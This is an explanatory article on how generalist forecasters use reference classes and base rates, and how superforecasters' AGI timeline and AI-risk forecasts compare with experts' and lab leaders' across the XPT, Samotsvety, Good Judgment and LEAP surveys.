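# Reference classes that generalist forecasters use for the arrival of transformative technology

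## What is a reference class, and why do good forecasters begin with one?

A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster judges similar enough to a new case to use in predicting its outcome. For example, a bank can estimate how likely a borrower is to repay by checking what share of similar borrowers repaid. The share of past cases that ended a certain way, or the time they took, is the base rate. Psychologists call this the outside view because it starts with other cases and considers the details of the present one later. The inside view starts with those details: the plan, the people, the causes at work and the foreseeable obstacles.

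For loans, there are thousands of past cases. Forecasters also use reference classes when there are few past cases and it is debatable how similar they are to the new one, as with technologies that would change work and society as much as farming or industry did. The main example is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that does nearly all cognitive work as well as people do. Generalist forecasters, who work across many subjects and do not specialise in AI, usually start with a reference class when they forecast AGI.

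The standard illustration of the two views is a textbook project that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes in *Beware the ‘inside view’*. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a high-school course on judgment and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. After about a year of Friday meetings, the team had a detailed outline, a couple of chapters and a few sample lessons. Kahneman asked everyone to write down privately how long a finished draft would take, and the guesses ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. He rated their own team slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and took another eight years to finish the book, which was never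 used.

Fox had known about the other teams all along, yet his own guess had been close to everyone else's. The team had extrapolated from its first chapters, which were easier than the rest and written when enthusiasm was highest. It could not have foreseen the divorces, illnesses and bureaucratic problems that followed. Each was unlikely, but some problem of this kind was likely in a long project. A base rate accounts for such problems without anyone having to identify them, because the other teams' results already include the effects of their own.

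The story is weak evidence, because Fox's figures were one man's recollection of some teams he knew, and Kahneman calls the accuracy of the resulting forecast a fluke. Kahneman's more general argument for the outside view is that the base rate of a well-chosen class gives the forecaster a roughly correct estimate and can show that the inside view is far off.

The procedure is the same for smaller questions. Suppose a household wants to know whether its new kitchen will be ready by the contract date, and the building firm has records of its last 40 kitchens (the numbers are invented). The firm finished 12 of the 40 on time, so the household starts at 30%. The cabinets for this kitchen are already in the warehouse, and the firm finished 8 of the 15 past jobs that began that way on time, or 53%. Fifteen cases is a small sample, so the household might settle on 45%. The builder's assurance that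 he will finish on time should not change the estimate if he gave the same assurance on all 40 jobs. The household adjusted its estimate by using a narrower class, and it could have picked a different one, such as all jobs begun in winter. Every case belongs to many classes, which is a serious difficulty in forecasting AGI.

### The tournament evidence

Most of the case for starting with base rates comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research programme that the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers launched in 2011. The project was one of five academic teams in a forecasting tournament that the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran until 2015. According to *Superforecasting* (Schoemaker and Tetlock, 2016), the tournament drew more than 25,000 forecasters, who made well over a million predictions on questions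 such as whether Greece would leave the eurozone.

The organisers scored them with the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened, counting 1 for an event that occurred and 0 for one that did not. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25, and lower is better. (The tournament summed the squares over all possible answers, which doubles these numbers for a yes-or-no question and leaves percentage comparisons alone.)

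Each year, the Good Judgment Project named the most accurate 2% of its volunteers superforecasters and put them together in teams for the following year. Roughly 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, according to *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019), a review of the project's data. Only about 2% would have done so if their success had been luck. Teamwork may explain part of this persistence, because forecasters in teams were on average 23% more accurate than individuals. Still, the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next was 0.65 across all forecasters, which is hard to explain without a good deal of skill.

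Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, tested whether other people can learn some of that skill. They randomly assigned volunteers to a training module or a control group and compared their accuracy in each of the four tournament years, on 100 to 150 questions a year. The module took less than an hour and taught people to look for comparison classes and base rates, average independent estimates, revise a forecast in proportion to new evidence and watch for common biases. Trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6 to 11% better than the control group's. That is a large improvement for so little training, but a small part of the project's overall lead. The project's combined forecasts beat the tournament's official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second.

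It is harder to tell how much of the gain from training came from base rates. In the first year, Chang and colleagues taught one group about base rates and another to build scenarios and question assumptions. The first group did 10% better than the controls, and the second did 11% better. In the fourth year, trained forecasters labelled their written explanations with the principles they had used. When the researchers tested all ten principles together, only comparison classes had a significant link with better scores. But the forecasters chose their own labels, and those who were already better may simply have used comparison classes more often. AI Impacts, the research group that published Kokotajlo's review, lists fifteen practices and traits associated with accuracy, roughly ordered by importance and confidence. Using the outside view is twelfth, well below past performance in the same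 domain and somewhat below domain expertise.

The project advised forecasters to start with the base rate (the outside view) and then adjust it for the specifics of the case (the inside view). The tournament gives no reason to think that forecasts based on the outside view alone would have been as accurate.

The larger limit for AGI is that the tournament questions were of a different kind. Kokotajlo says they mostly looked more than a month but less than a year ahead, and that the organisers chose them so that a reasonable answer would fall between 10% and 90%. One was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013. Such questions have plenty of precedents, and a forecaster soon learns whether the chosen class worked. Kokotajlo concludes that the data do not bear directly on forecasts of advanced AI. He would still use the outside view there, and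 far more than comes naturally, because people who did well on one sort of geopolitical question tended to do well on others, which suggests a general skill. That seems a fair guess, but it extrapolates from forecasts over months to forecasts over decades.

### Forecasts over ten and twenty-five years

Very few researchers have scored forecasts over longer spans. Old predictions are often too vague to mark right or wrong, as the grant-maker Open Philanthropy points out, and new 25-year forecasts can't be scored for 25 years. The best evidence comes from a side project of Tetlock's whose forecasts are now old enough to score. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) examines forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years.

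Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chance that each country on a list would declare itself a nuclear power after a test explosion. The 1997 group also estimated the chance that particular borders would change or regions secede. The researchers compared specialists with educated non-specialists, and both with a simple rule that always forecast the base rate. The rule had an unfair advantage because the researchers took its base rates from the actual outcomes, which nobody could have known at the time.

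| Subject | Years ahead | Cases that changed | Brier score of base-rate rule | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status | 5 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status | 10 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status | 25 | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

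Some skill lasted for 25 years, even among non-specialists, though by then their lead over the base-rate rule had shrunk to about 0.02 on both subjects. Specialists did clearly better than non-specialists on nuclear weapons but no better on borders. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the nuclear specialists shared knowledge that outsiders lacked, such as which governments had active programmes and which ones outside pressure could restrain. Whether AI specialists have similar knowledge matters a great deal for AGI forecasts, but a study of nuclear weapons and borders cannot settle that question.

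These people were also not superforecasters, whom the Good Judgment Project first identified in 2012, after its first tournament year. The paper acknowledges other weaknesses. The questions covered slow-moving subjects, to give forecasters a reasonable chance. Participants spent about a minute on each country and had to round to the nearest tenth, so 65% of all answers were zero. Many also raised their estimates too little as the period grew longer. A forecaster who sees a 20% chance in five years, and expects the risk to stay constant, should give 67% for 25 years. Most people whose five-year estimate was 10% or more gave longer-term estimates that were too low by this calculation.

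Even the base rates in the table depend on which cases are counted. Tetlock and colleagues counted only plausible candidates for nuclear weapons, 21 in each year. Three of the 21 on the 1988 list (India, Pakistan and North Korea) later declared themselves nuclear powers, a rate of 14%. If the count included all of the roughly 200 countries, even Iceland and Fiji, the rate would be 1.5%.

The study's question most similar to forecasting AGI was about an event with no recent precedent. In 1997 the participants also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat, which had not happened since 1945. Proliferation specialists put the chance over the next ten years at 5%, and non-specialists put it at 13%. No such attack came, so the specialists scored better. If one had, they would have scored worse, 0.85 against 0.73. The outcome of a single event is weak evidence of whose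 probability was better, and the arrival of AGI is also a single event.

### Three events inside one forecast

Before choosing a reference class, a forecaster has to decide which event to forecast. People use "the arrival of AGI" for three events that may be decades apart. The first is the creation of a system that meets the definition, perhaps in one laboratory. The second is the widespread use of such systems by businesses and households. The third is a change in the economy that shows up in national statistics on growth, wages or employment.

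AGI has to exist before it can be widely used, and it has to be widely used before it can transform the economy. A consistent forecaster therefore cannot think wide use by 2050 is more probable than existence by 2050, or that a transformed economy by then is more probable than either. If she gives AGI a 50% chance of existing by 2040 and expects wide use to take another 20 years, her median estimate for wide use is about 2060. Someone who hears only the later date might think she is sceptical about the technology, when her doubts are about how quickly people will adopt it.

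A similar gap between having a system and feeling its effects appeared when the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasts of long-run risks, brought together 22 people with sharply opposed views on the dangers of AI. Here the effect was catastrophe rather than economic growth. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, describes the results in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The worried group put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.1%. Yet the two groups nearly agreed on whether powerful AI would exist by then, defined as systems that exceed human cognitive performance in at least 95% of economically relevant domains. The sceptics gave this a 90% chance and the worried group 88%. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics saw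 a 30% chance of very bad outcomes from AI, and the worried group 40%. Much of their disagreement was about how soon the consequences would follow. Karger adds that the groups may have interpreted the definition of powerful AI differently, so they could agree less about its arrival than the figures suggest.

Forecasting when a technology will first exist, when it will be widely used, and when it will change the economy requires different past cases. The natural cases for its existence are earlier attempts at hard technical goals, and earlier predictions that researchers were about to reach them. The natural cases for wide use are inventions such as the electric motor, and the time they took to spread from the first working model to the ordinary factory. The natural record for economic change is the history of growth, including the few occasions when growth shifted to a different pace. The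 decades that electrification took are the wrong base rate for the arrival of the first working AGI, because they measure how long an invention took to be adopted after it already worked.

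## Do superforecasters still expect AGI later than AI specialists do?

In 2022, superforecasters expected advanced AI about 14 years later than AI specialists did. By the spring of 2026 that gap had closed, at least between superforecasters and a broad panel of experts. On the same question, the superforecasters' median date was three years earlier than the experts'. Both groups still expect AGI much later than the people who run the leading AI companies do.

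Most of the numbers come from four projects. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) over four months in 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, by Rose Hadshar and the institute, gives the tournament's AI dates. Samotsvety, a small group of forecasters with a record mostly on questions that resolve within a year, published its estimates in January 2023. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, collected forecasts from superforecasters in 2022 and 2023. Since 2025 the institute has also surveyed LEAP, a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public introduced in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's latest AGI dates.

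| Project and date | Event in the question | Generalist forecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT, October 2022 | The philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 27–32 superforecasters: 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050, 74.8% by 2100 | 5 AI specialists: 9% by 2030, 46% by 2050, 87% by 2100 |
| XPT, October 2022 | A single "advanced AI" system meets four criteria | 32–34 superforecasters: median 2060 | 9 AI specialists: median 2046 |
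| XPT follow-up survey, November 2022 to February 2023 | Cheap AI can fully substitute for human labour, or AI transforms the world as profoundly | 78 superforecasters: 13% by 2070 | 23 AI specialists: 20% by 2070 |
| Samotsvety, January 2023 | A system passes an adversarial Turing test against a top-5% human who can consult experts | 8 forecasters: 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050, 81% by 2100 | None |
| Good Judgment, May 2023 | AGI exists by 1 January of the given year | 21 superforecasters at first, others later: 12% by 2043, 40% by 2070, 60% by 2100 | None |
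| LEAP, April to May 2026 | More than half of the panelists agree that AGI exists | Superforecasters (60 at the panel's launch): 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 | Experts (over 300 at launch): 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |

### The gap in 2022

The XPT's organisers rewarded forecasters both for accuracy and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Even after months of discussion, superforecasters and experts disagreed on most questions, and they disagreed most about AI.

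On the question about Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, the AI specialists' probability for 2050 was more than twice the superforecasters'. For 2100 the probabilities were much closer, at 87% for the specialists and 74.8% for the superforecasters. Both groups thought AGI more likely than not this century, so they disagreed mainly about when it would come.

The "advanced AI" question had more concrete criteria. A single publicly known system had to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges try to identify the machine and human contestants try to prove they are human. It also had to answer questions across many fields, solve job-interview programming problems, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in the equivalent of 100 hours of play or less. The superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120. The specialists' median was 2046, with a range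 from 2029 to 2100. Although the medians were 14 years apart, the ranges were wide and largely overlapped, so the two groups did not differ much.

The number of AI specialists who answered each question, five or nine, is also very small. But the tournament's experts as a whole, including those from other fields, gave almost the same answers as the AI specialists for 2050 (45.5%) and for the date of advanced AI (2046), so the gap with superforecasters does not depend on a handful of people. The forecasts for 2030 are less reliable, because the wider group of experts gave 3% while the five specialists gave 9%.

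### Why 13% by 2070 is an odd figure

In the institute's survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. During the tournament, however, superforecasters had given a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. If both questions were about the same event, the probability for 2070 should be at least as high as the one for 2050. A straight line between the tournament answers for 2050 and 2100 gives about 42% for 2070, more than three times the survey figure.

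But the questions were about different events. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour, or a transformation as profound as such AI would bring. Bostrom might well declare long before then that AGI exists. In addition, 78 superforecasters answered the survey, whereas only about 30 had answered the Bostrom question. The survey respondents worked alone, and the institute offered them no reward for accuracy.

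The change in wording is probably the main reason the superforecasters' AGI forecast fell between the tournament and the survey. The institute asked them one question about economic growth both times, and their median barely changed (2.75% in the tournament and 3% in the survey), which suggests that the new format did not lower their answers in general. The AI specialists' AGI figure also fell, from 46% by 2050 to 20% by 2070, so the drop was not limited to superforecasters. OpenAI released ChatGPT during the survey, which should have raised the answers if it had any effect.

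Good Judgment's panel of superforecasters gave AGI a 40% chance by 2070, close to the 42% interpolated from the tournament. A straight line between their answers for 2043 and 2070 gives 19% for 2050, compared with the tournament's 20.5%. The two panels' forecasts up to 2070 look much alike, though the panels may have shared some members and were asked different questions. The 13% is the outlier, and quoting it alone makes superforecasters seem far more sceptical than they were.

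### Skilled forecasters who disagreed

The superforecasters behind Good Judgment's numbers also disagreed widely. The company asked 21 of them to review a report on the dangers of power-seeking AI. Working alone in September 2022, they estimated the chance that by 2070 it would be possible and affordable to build AI systems with advanced abilities that can plan and understand their strategic position. Their answers ranged from 5% to 91.5%, with a median of 67.5%.

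Ten of the 21 had expertise in AI. Their median was 75%, compared with 60% for the other eleven. This fits the idea that people who know more about AI expect AGI sooner, but expertise explains little of the spread, since each group included people below 10% and people at 90% or more.

The superforecasters later discussed the questions as a team, and others joined them. By May 2023 the median for this question had risen to 80%, while the same panel's figure for AGI existing by 2070 was 40%. This question had a lower bar because the system only had to be feasible, not built, and did not have to match people at nearly all cognitive work.

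Samotsvety's estimates are the clearest sign that skilled forecasters don't necessarily expect AGI to arrive late. The eight members who took part gave AGI, on average, a 31% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 63% chance by 2050, and their median years averaged 2041. These probabilities are well above those of the XPT's superforecasters, who had finished their forecasts less than three months earlier, and also above those of its AI specialists. Even the lowest of the eight members' forecasts for 2030 was 20%, compared with the XPT superforecasters' 1%.

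Definitions can explain only part of this. Samotsvety used a hard Turing test, which its members agreed to interpret "in spirit" so that technicalities would not decide the outcome. The XPT's definition of advanced AI also required passing an adversarial Turing test, among other criteria, and superforecasters put its arrival at 2060.

Samotsvety itself warns of a likelier cause: the members who chose to take part may have been those who find AI important. The group's forecast had also risen quickly. In the previous round, a very similar set of people gave only a 32% chance of AGI by late 2042. Members said they had since had more time to think and had used the latest systems, and that most of them now relied less on general statistical rules and more on how AI progress might unfold year by year.

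What superforecasters appear to think depends on which of them took part. The XPT and Good Judgment had more forecasters than Samotsvety, so they better reflect what a typical superforecaster believed, but their AGI forecasts are not necessarily more accurate. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* points out that nobody has evaluated superforecasters over periods this long.

### The reversal in 2026

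LEAP defines AGI strictly, as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it must cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked panelists how likely it was that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and when this would happen if it did.

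Superforecasters and experts both gave a median probability of 80%. Assuming that AGI came before 2100, the superforecasters' median year was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. Under the same assumption, the experts gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Three years is a small difference compared with that spread, so it would be safer to say that the two groups now agree than that superforecasters now expect AGI earlier.

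These dates need an adjustment before anyone sets them beside the earlier ones, because they leave out the 20% chance that the panel never reaches agreement this century. Half of 80% is 40%, so superforecasters in effect gave AGI about a 40% chance by 2047, and experts gave it about 40% by 2050. On the same arithmetic, the experts' overall probability reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. (Multiplying two medians is a rough method, since the middle person on one question need not be the middle person on the other.)

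The gap appears to have closed mainly because superforecasters raised their forecasts, from 20.5% by 2050 in the XPT to about 40% by 2047 in LEAP, while the experts' forecasts fell from about 46% by 2050 to about 40%. LEAP's definition is demanding, so an easier question is unlikely to explain the superforecasters' rise. The experts' figures are harder to interpret because the XPT's specialists were a few people at a tournament about existential risk, whereas LEAP's experts include economists and policy researchers as well as computer scientists and people in industry. A panel of only specialists like the XPT's might still give earlier dates than superforecasters do.

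LEAP has published no change to the AGI dates since then. The next wave of the survey covered catastrophes, authoritarianism and cybercrime. The wave after that ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026 and covered possible benefits such as longer lives and greater wealth, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

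### Which changes over time are real?

The best evidence of a change comes from LEAP, which asked the same people twice about AI's effect on society by 2040, using a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade" such as the credit card, and level 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The gap between the groups shrank by about half in nine months. The superforecasters still expected slightly less impact than the experts did, which is another reason to give little weight to their earlier AGI date.

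Samotsvety's two rounds are also fairly comparable, because nearly the same people took part. Good Judgment's figures, which rose from 67.5% to 80%, are less comparable because new forecasters joined in between. Figures from different projects are even less comparable, because both the forecasters and the definition of AGI differ.

The wording of a question alone can shift the forecast date by decades. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) cite a large 2023 survey of AI researchers. The researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. Their median date for the full automation of labour, when machines could take over every occupation, was 2116. The 69-year difference between these two answers is almost five times the gap between superforecasters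 and AI specialists in 2022. LEAP's superforecasters also gave 2047, but they answered three years later and about a different event.

LEAP's first report, from November 2025, contained an error that affects its use as an earlier baseline. It said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the world in 2030 best matching a scenario of "rapid" AI progress, but the institute had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose that scenario. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal shows why a forecast of a vote share is not a probability. As an invented example, suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance. She expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% to choose it if it does not. Her best estimate of the vote share is 21.5%, more than double her probability of rapid progress.

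The institute corrected the wording and said the report's main findings were unaffected. But at least one superforecaster on the panel has said that he misread the question, and others probably did too, so nobody can be sure what the 23% measures. The 2026 question on AGI avoids this problem by asking for the probability that a majority will agree. Each answer still depends on both the panelist's view of AI and her view of how her colleagues will judge it.

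### The people who run the laboratories

Leaders of AI companies expect AGI about two decades earlier than either group on the LEAP panel. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues reported that some credible forecasters, including leaders of frontier AI laboratories, expected AGI roughly between 2027 and 2030.

Individual predictions vary more than that. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted AI systems better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. The same month, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that AGI would probably arrive during the US presidential term that ends in January 2029. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in August 2025 that AGI might take five to ten years, possibly nearer five. The end of his range, 2035, is 12 years before the LEAP superforecasters' median of 2047.

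These dates also change over time. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks people who have published at least two forecasts, using similar but not identical definitions. During 2025, Amodei and several independent forecasters moved their dates later. Everyone on the list who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. LEAP asked its panelists about AGI just after that, so some of the superforecasters' apparent shift since 2022 may reflect a temporary change in opinion that spring.

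Public statements by AI company leaders seldom include a precise definition or a probability, and they may not represent the views of people who work in AI. In LEAP's first three waves, in 2025, industry professionals as a group made much the same forecasts as economists, computer scientists and policy experts. But only 20 of the 76 industry professionals worked at one of five leading AI companies, too few to show whether staff there share their leaders' expectations.

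## Which past events do superforecasters compare AGI with?

XPT forecasters who expected AGI late compared it with about 75 years of AI predictions, many of which had failed. Those who expected it sooner pointed to recent milestones that researchers had reached earlier than forecast. Sceptical superforecasters judged AGI's likely effects on the world more by comparison with older technologies, which often spread slowly, and with past false alarms.

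The XPT's organisers put forecasters into teams and asked each team to write a rationale summarising its members' main arguments. Hadshar quotes at least nine teams on questions about AGI, advanced AI and AI catastrophes. The quotations identify the team but not the person, so they don't show how many members held a view, or whether a superforecaster or an expert put it forward.

### The record of AI predictions

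In its rationale on the date of advanced AI, one team thought the main difference between its early and late forecasts was the period of AI history used for comparison. A few members expected advanced AI within a decade because they projected forward from the impressive models of the previous year or two. Others took the "long view", noting that AI as a concept was about 75 years old and that many optimistic predictions in that time had "failed to account for potential challenges".

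The teams that used this argument offered little data for it. Two of them named the futurist Ray Kurzweil as someone whose bold predictions had not come true. One cited two Wikipedia articles, a list of past predictions about AI and an article on Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. That team also admitted that past predictions about technology were not always too optimistic. Such lists are a poor sample because people remember bold predictions better than cautious ones. Neither team counted how many predictions had succeeded or failed.

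A third team cited Kurzweil to support early dates. It argued for deferring to people who had studied the subject at length, and named him alongside Ajeya Cotra, who had estimated for Open Philanthropy when enough computing power for transformative AI would be affordable.

The same period can also support the opposite conclusion. On a question about AI catastrophe, one team reported that some members had looked at how much data processing had improved over the previous 78 years. They argued that if even a fraction of that improvement continued, computers would be far more powerful within a couple of decades. Whether to give this trend more weight than the repeated failure of predictions about intelligent machines depends on whether a lack of computing power had held AGI back. The teams disagreed about that. Some members thought larger versions of existing systems might be enough, and others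 thought AGI would need a new idea.

Forecasters took failed predictions as a reason to expect AGI later, but not as a reason to doubt that it would come. One team wrote that predictions of the future tend to be "wildly optimistic", and used this to support a chance of AGI close to 0% by 2030, 15–40% by 2050 and around 70% by 2100. This argument explains the low number for 2030, but not why the number for 2100 is 70% rather than 30% or 95%, because forecasters can know that past predictions were too early without knowing how much later the right date is.

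### Optimistic experts

Several teams also argued that people who predict AGI tend to be optimistic. One mentioned "the optimism that experts in a field typically have" about the speed of developments. Another wrote that AI experts and enthusiasts had been extremely optimistic in the past, and that their forecasts should be taken with a grain of salt, "as should all expert forecasts".

The teams tended to combine this argument with the one about failed AI predictions, but the two support different corrections. If specialists in every field expect their own breakthroughs too soon, a forecaster should push back only the dates that AI specialists give. If predictions about AI have been too early whoever made them, outsiders' dates should be pushed back too. One team did extend the charge of optimism to outsiders, citing an argument that Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, was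 also too optimistic about technology. Another team defended Metaculus's record as solid.

Experts have also underestimated AI progress. One team noted that AI was often progressing faster in particular domains than experts had predicted, but added that this kind of AI "is not the same as AGI". Experts could well underestimate next year's test scores while still expecting AGI too soon. A forecaster who wants to correct for experts' bias therefore needs their track record on the same kind of question, which doesn't exist yet for AGI.

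### Methods that stalled and milestones that came early

Another comparison is with earlier machine learning methods, which one team said had dramatically expanded what AI could do, "only to run up against the limits of what that paradigm was capable of". The team thought that simply extending a trend line hides this risk. Progress with a method may follow an S-curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, and then flattens. The team argued that during the steep part, nobody can tell from the curve where it will begin to flatten.

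Other teams cited experts who believed that deep learning, the method behind today's leading systems, would need a fundamental breakthrough to reach AGI. This comparison is a good reason for wider uncertainty, but it does not supply a date. It should also include how long researchers took to find the next method after each stall, because a short gap would delay AGI by only a few years.

The team that warned about stalled methods also gave reasons for early dates. It cited machine learning's "recent track record" of "reaching milestones faster than expected", and said that AI researchers had often achieved seemingly impossible tasks within a decade or two of defining them. On that basis, it thought advanced AI might come as early as the late 2020s or early 2030s. Another team pointed to Gato, a single DeepMind model that performed many different tasks, and to the improvement from the language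 model GPT-2 to its successor, GPT-3.

That team also used changes in other people's forecasts as evidence. On Metaculus, the median date for a weak form of AGI had moved six years closer during 2022, and the date for a stronger form had moved 15 years closer in recent months. The team added that AI researchers surveyed in 2022 expected human-level machine intelligence in 37 years, compared with 45 years in a 2016 survey, and described this as a timeline eight years shorter. But six of those years had passed between the surveys, so the expected date had moved only from 2061 to 2059. The survey was therefore much weaker evidence of surprise at recent progress than the Metaculus forecasts were.

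The tournament's short-term questions could, in principle, show whose comparisons worked better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall. But the tournament also covered nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, so this result is weak evidence of how the two groups compare on AI.

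### How one superforecaster gets from a comparison to a number

The quoted rationales rarely show how forecasters turned a comparison into a probability. In *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, explains two of his forecasts to Reynolds step by step. Both are about AI, though not AGI, and he treats base rates differently in each.

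The first question was what share of US ride-hailing trips self-driving cars would provide in 2027 and 2030. The share at the end of 2024 was 0.27%. Mayland looked at how quickly earlier technologies had spread and judged that self-driving taxis were probably at the start of the steep part of the S-curve. A Goldman Sachs analysis and figures from the robotaxi company Waymo suggested that the number of trips was doubling every year, so he forecast 2.2% for 2027 (three doublings of 0.27%) and 17.3% for 2030 (three more doublings).

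Mayland used earlier technologies to judge what stage the taxis had reached, but based his numbers on the taxis' own growth. He also imagined how his forecast could prove too high or too low, for example if an accident led to a regulatory backlash. LEAP's median expert expected 7.3% in 2027, more than three times his figure. Mayland suspected that he gave more weight than the experts to regulation and other practical barriers. The gap was much smaller for 2030, for which *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gives an expert median of 20%.

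The other question was whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute selected these seven mathematics problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one. Reynolds suggested a base rate of one solution every 25 years. Mayland thought this was too generous because the problems were much older than the prize, about 100 years old on average.

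Rough calculations give different forecasts depending on how the base rate is measured. At one solution every 25 years, the chance of another within five years is about 18%. If seven problems have been open for an average of 100 years and mathematicians have solved one, the rate is one solution per 700 problem-years. With six problems left, the chance of a solution within five years is then about 4%. Both figures cover solutions by anyone, with or without AI.

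Mayland forecast 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The median superforecaster on the panel gave 20.5% for 2030. The biggest influence on Mayland's forecast was Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind saying in early 2025 that the company might be a year and a half away from solving one of the problems. Mayland had to judge whether this was hype, and he gave it considerable weight. He also thought very powerful AI was fairly likely by 2040.

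For 2027, however, Mayland gave only 2%, because the institute does not recognise a solution until at least two years after publication, which left almost no time. This rule affected his forecast more than any historical comparison. His working for 2030 suggests that a forecaster can start from a base rate and end up far from it. He gave a laboratory leader's claim the kind of weight that several XPT teams had warned against, and he may have been right.

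### Slow change or a smarter species

The sharpest disagreement over comparisons arose in April and May 2023, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposed views on AI catastrophe. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call the exercise an adversarial collaboration, meaning that opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had each put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the XPT. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. The organisers found these 11 partly through Open Philanthropy, which funded the study.

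Over eight weeks, the participants argued on a forum and in video calls, where members of opposing groups had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Together with the organisers, they proposed about 250 possible "cruxes", events by 2030 that might change people's minds, and made forecasts about the most promising ones.

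Their views hardly moved. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 (extinction, or a collapse from which humanity does not recover) went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited growing attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public. Only one mentioned a base rate, which was how often other species had died out after humans appeared. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so simple misunderstanding is unlikely to explain why they still disagreed.

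Rosenberg and colleagues found that both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claims are extraordinary. The skeptical group thought it extraordinary to claim that AI will kill everyone, because humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned group thought it extraordinary to claim that humans will go on surviving alongside something smarter than they are. They compared advanced AI with the arrival of humans, which often led to the extinction of less intelligent species, including large mammals on most continents.

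Vox's *Why can't anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024) described this as a disagreement about the burden of proof. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study placed that burden on the concerned group, because nobody had ever built AGI or a technology capable of wiping out humanity. The commenter thought this might explain why the group relied on long theoretical arguments. Another reader agreed but replied that long arguments about the future are still usually wrong. These are commentators' interpretations, and the forecasters may not have seen the dispute that way.

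The sceptics also tended to assume that the world changes slowly. They applied this mainly to the consequences of powerful AI, since the two groups nearly agreed about its arrival. The median year in which the sceptics expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group. The sceptics gave a 2% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in at least one year by 2070, compared with the concerned group's 43%. The sceptics' highest estimate, 11.2%, was below the concerned group's lowest, 15%.

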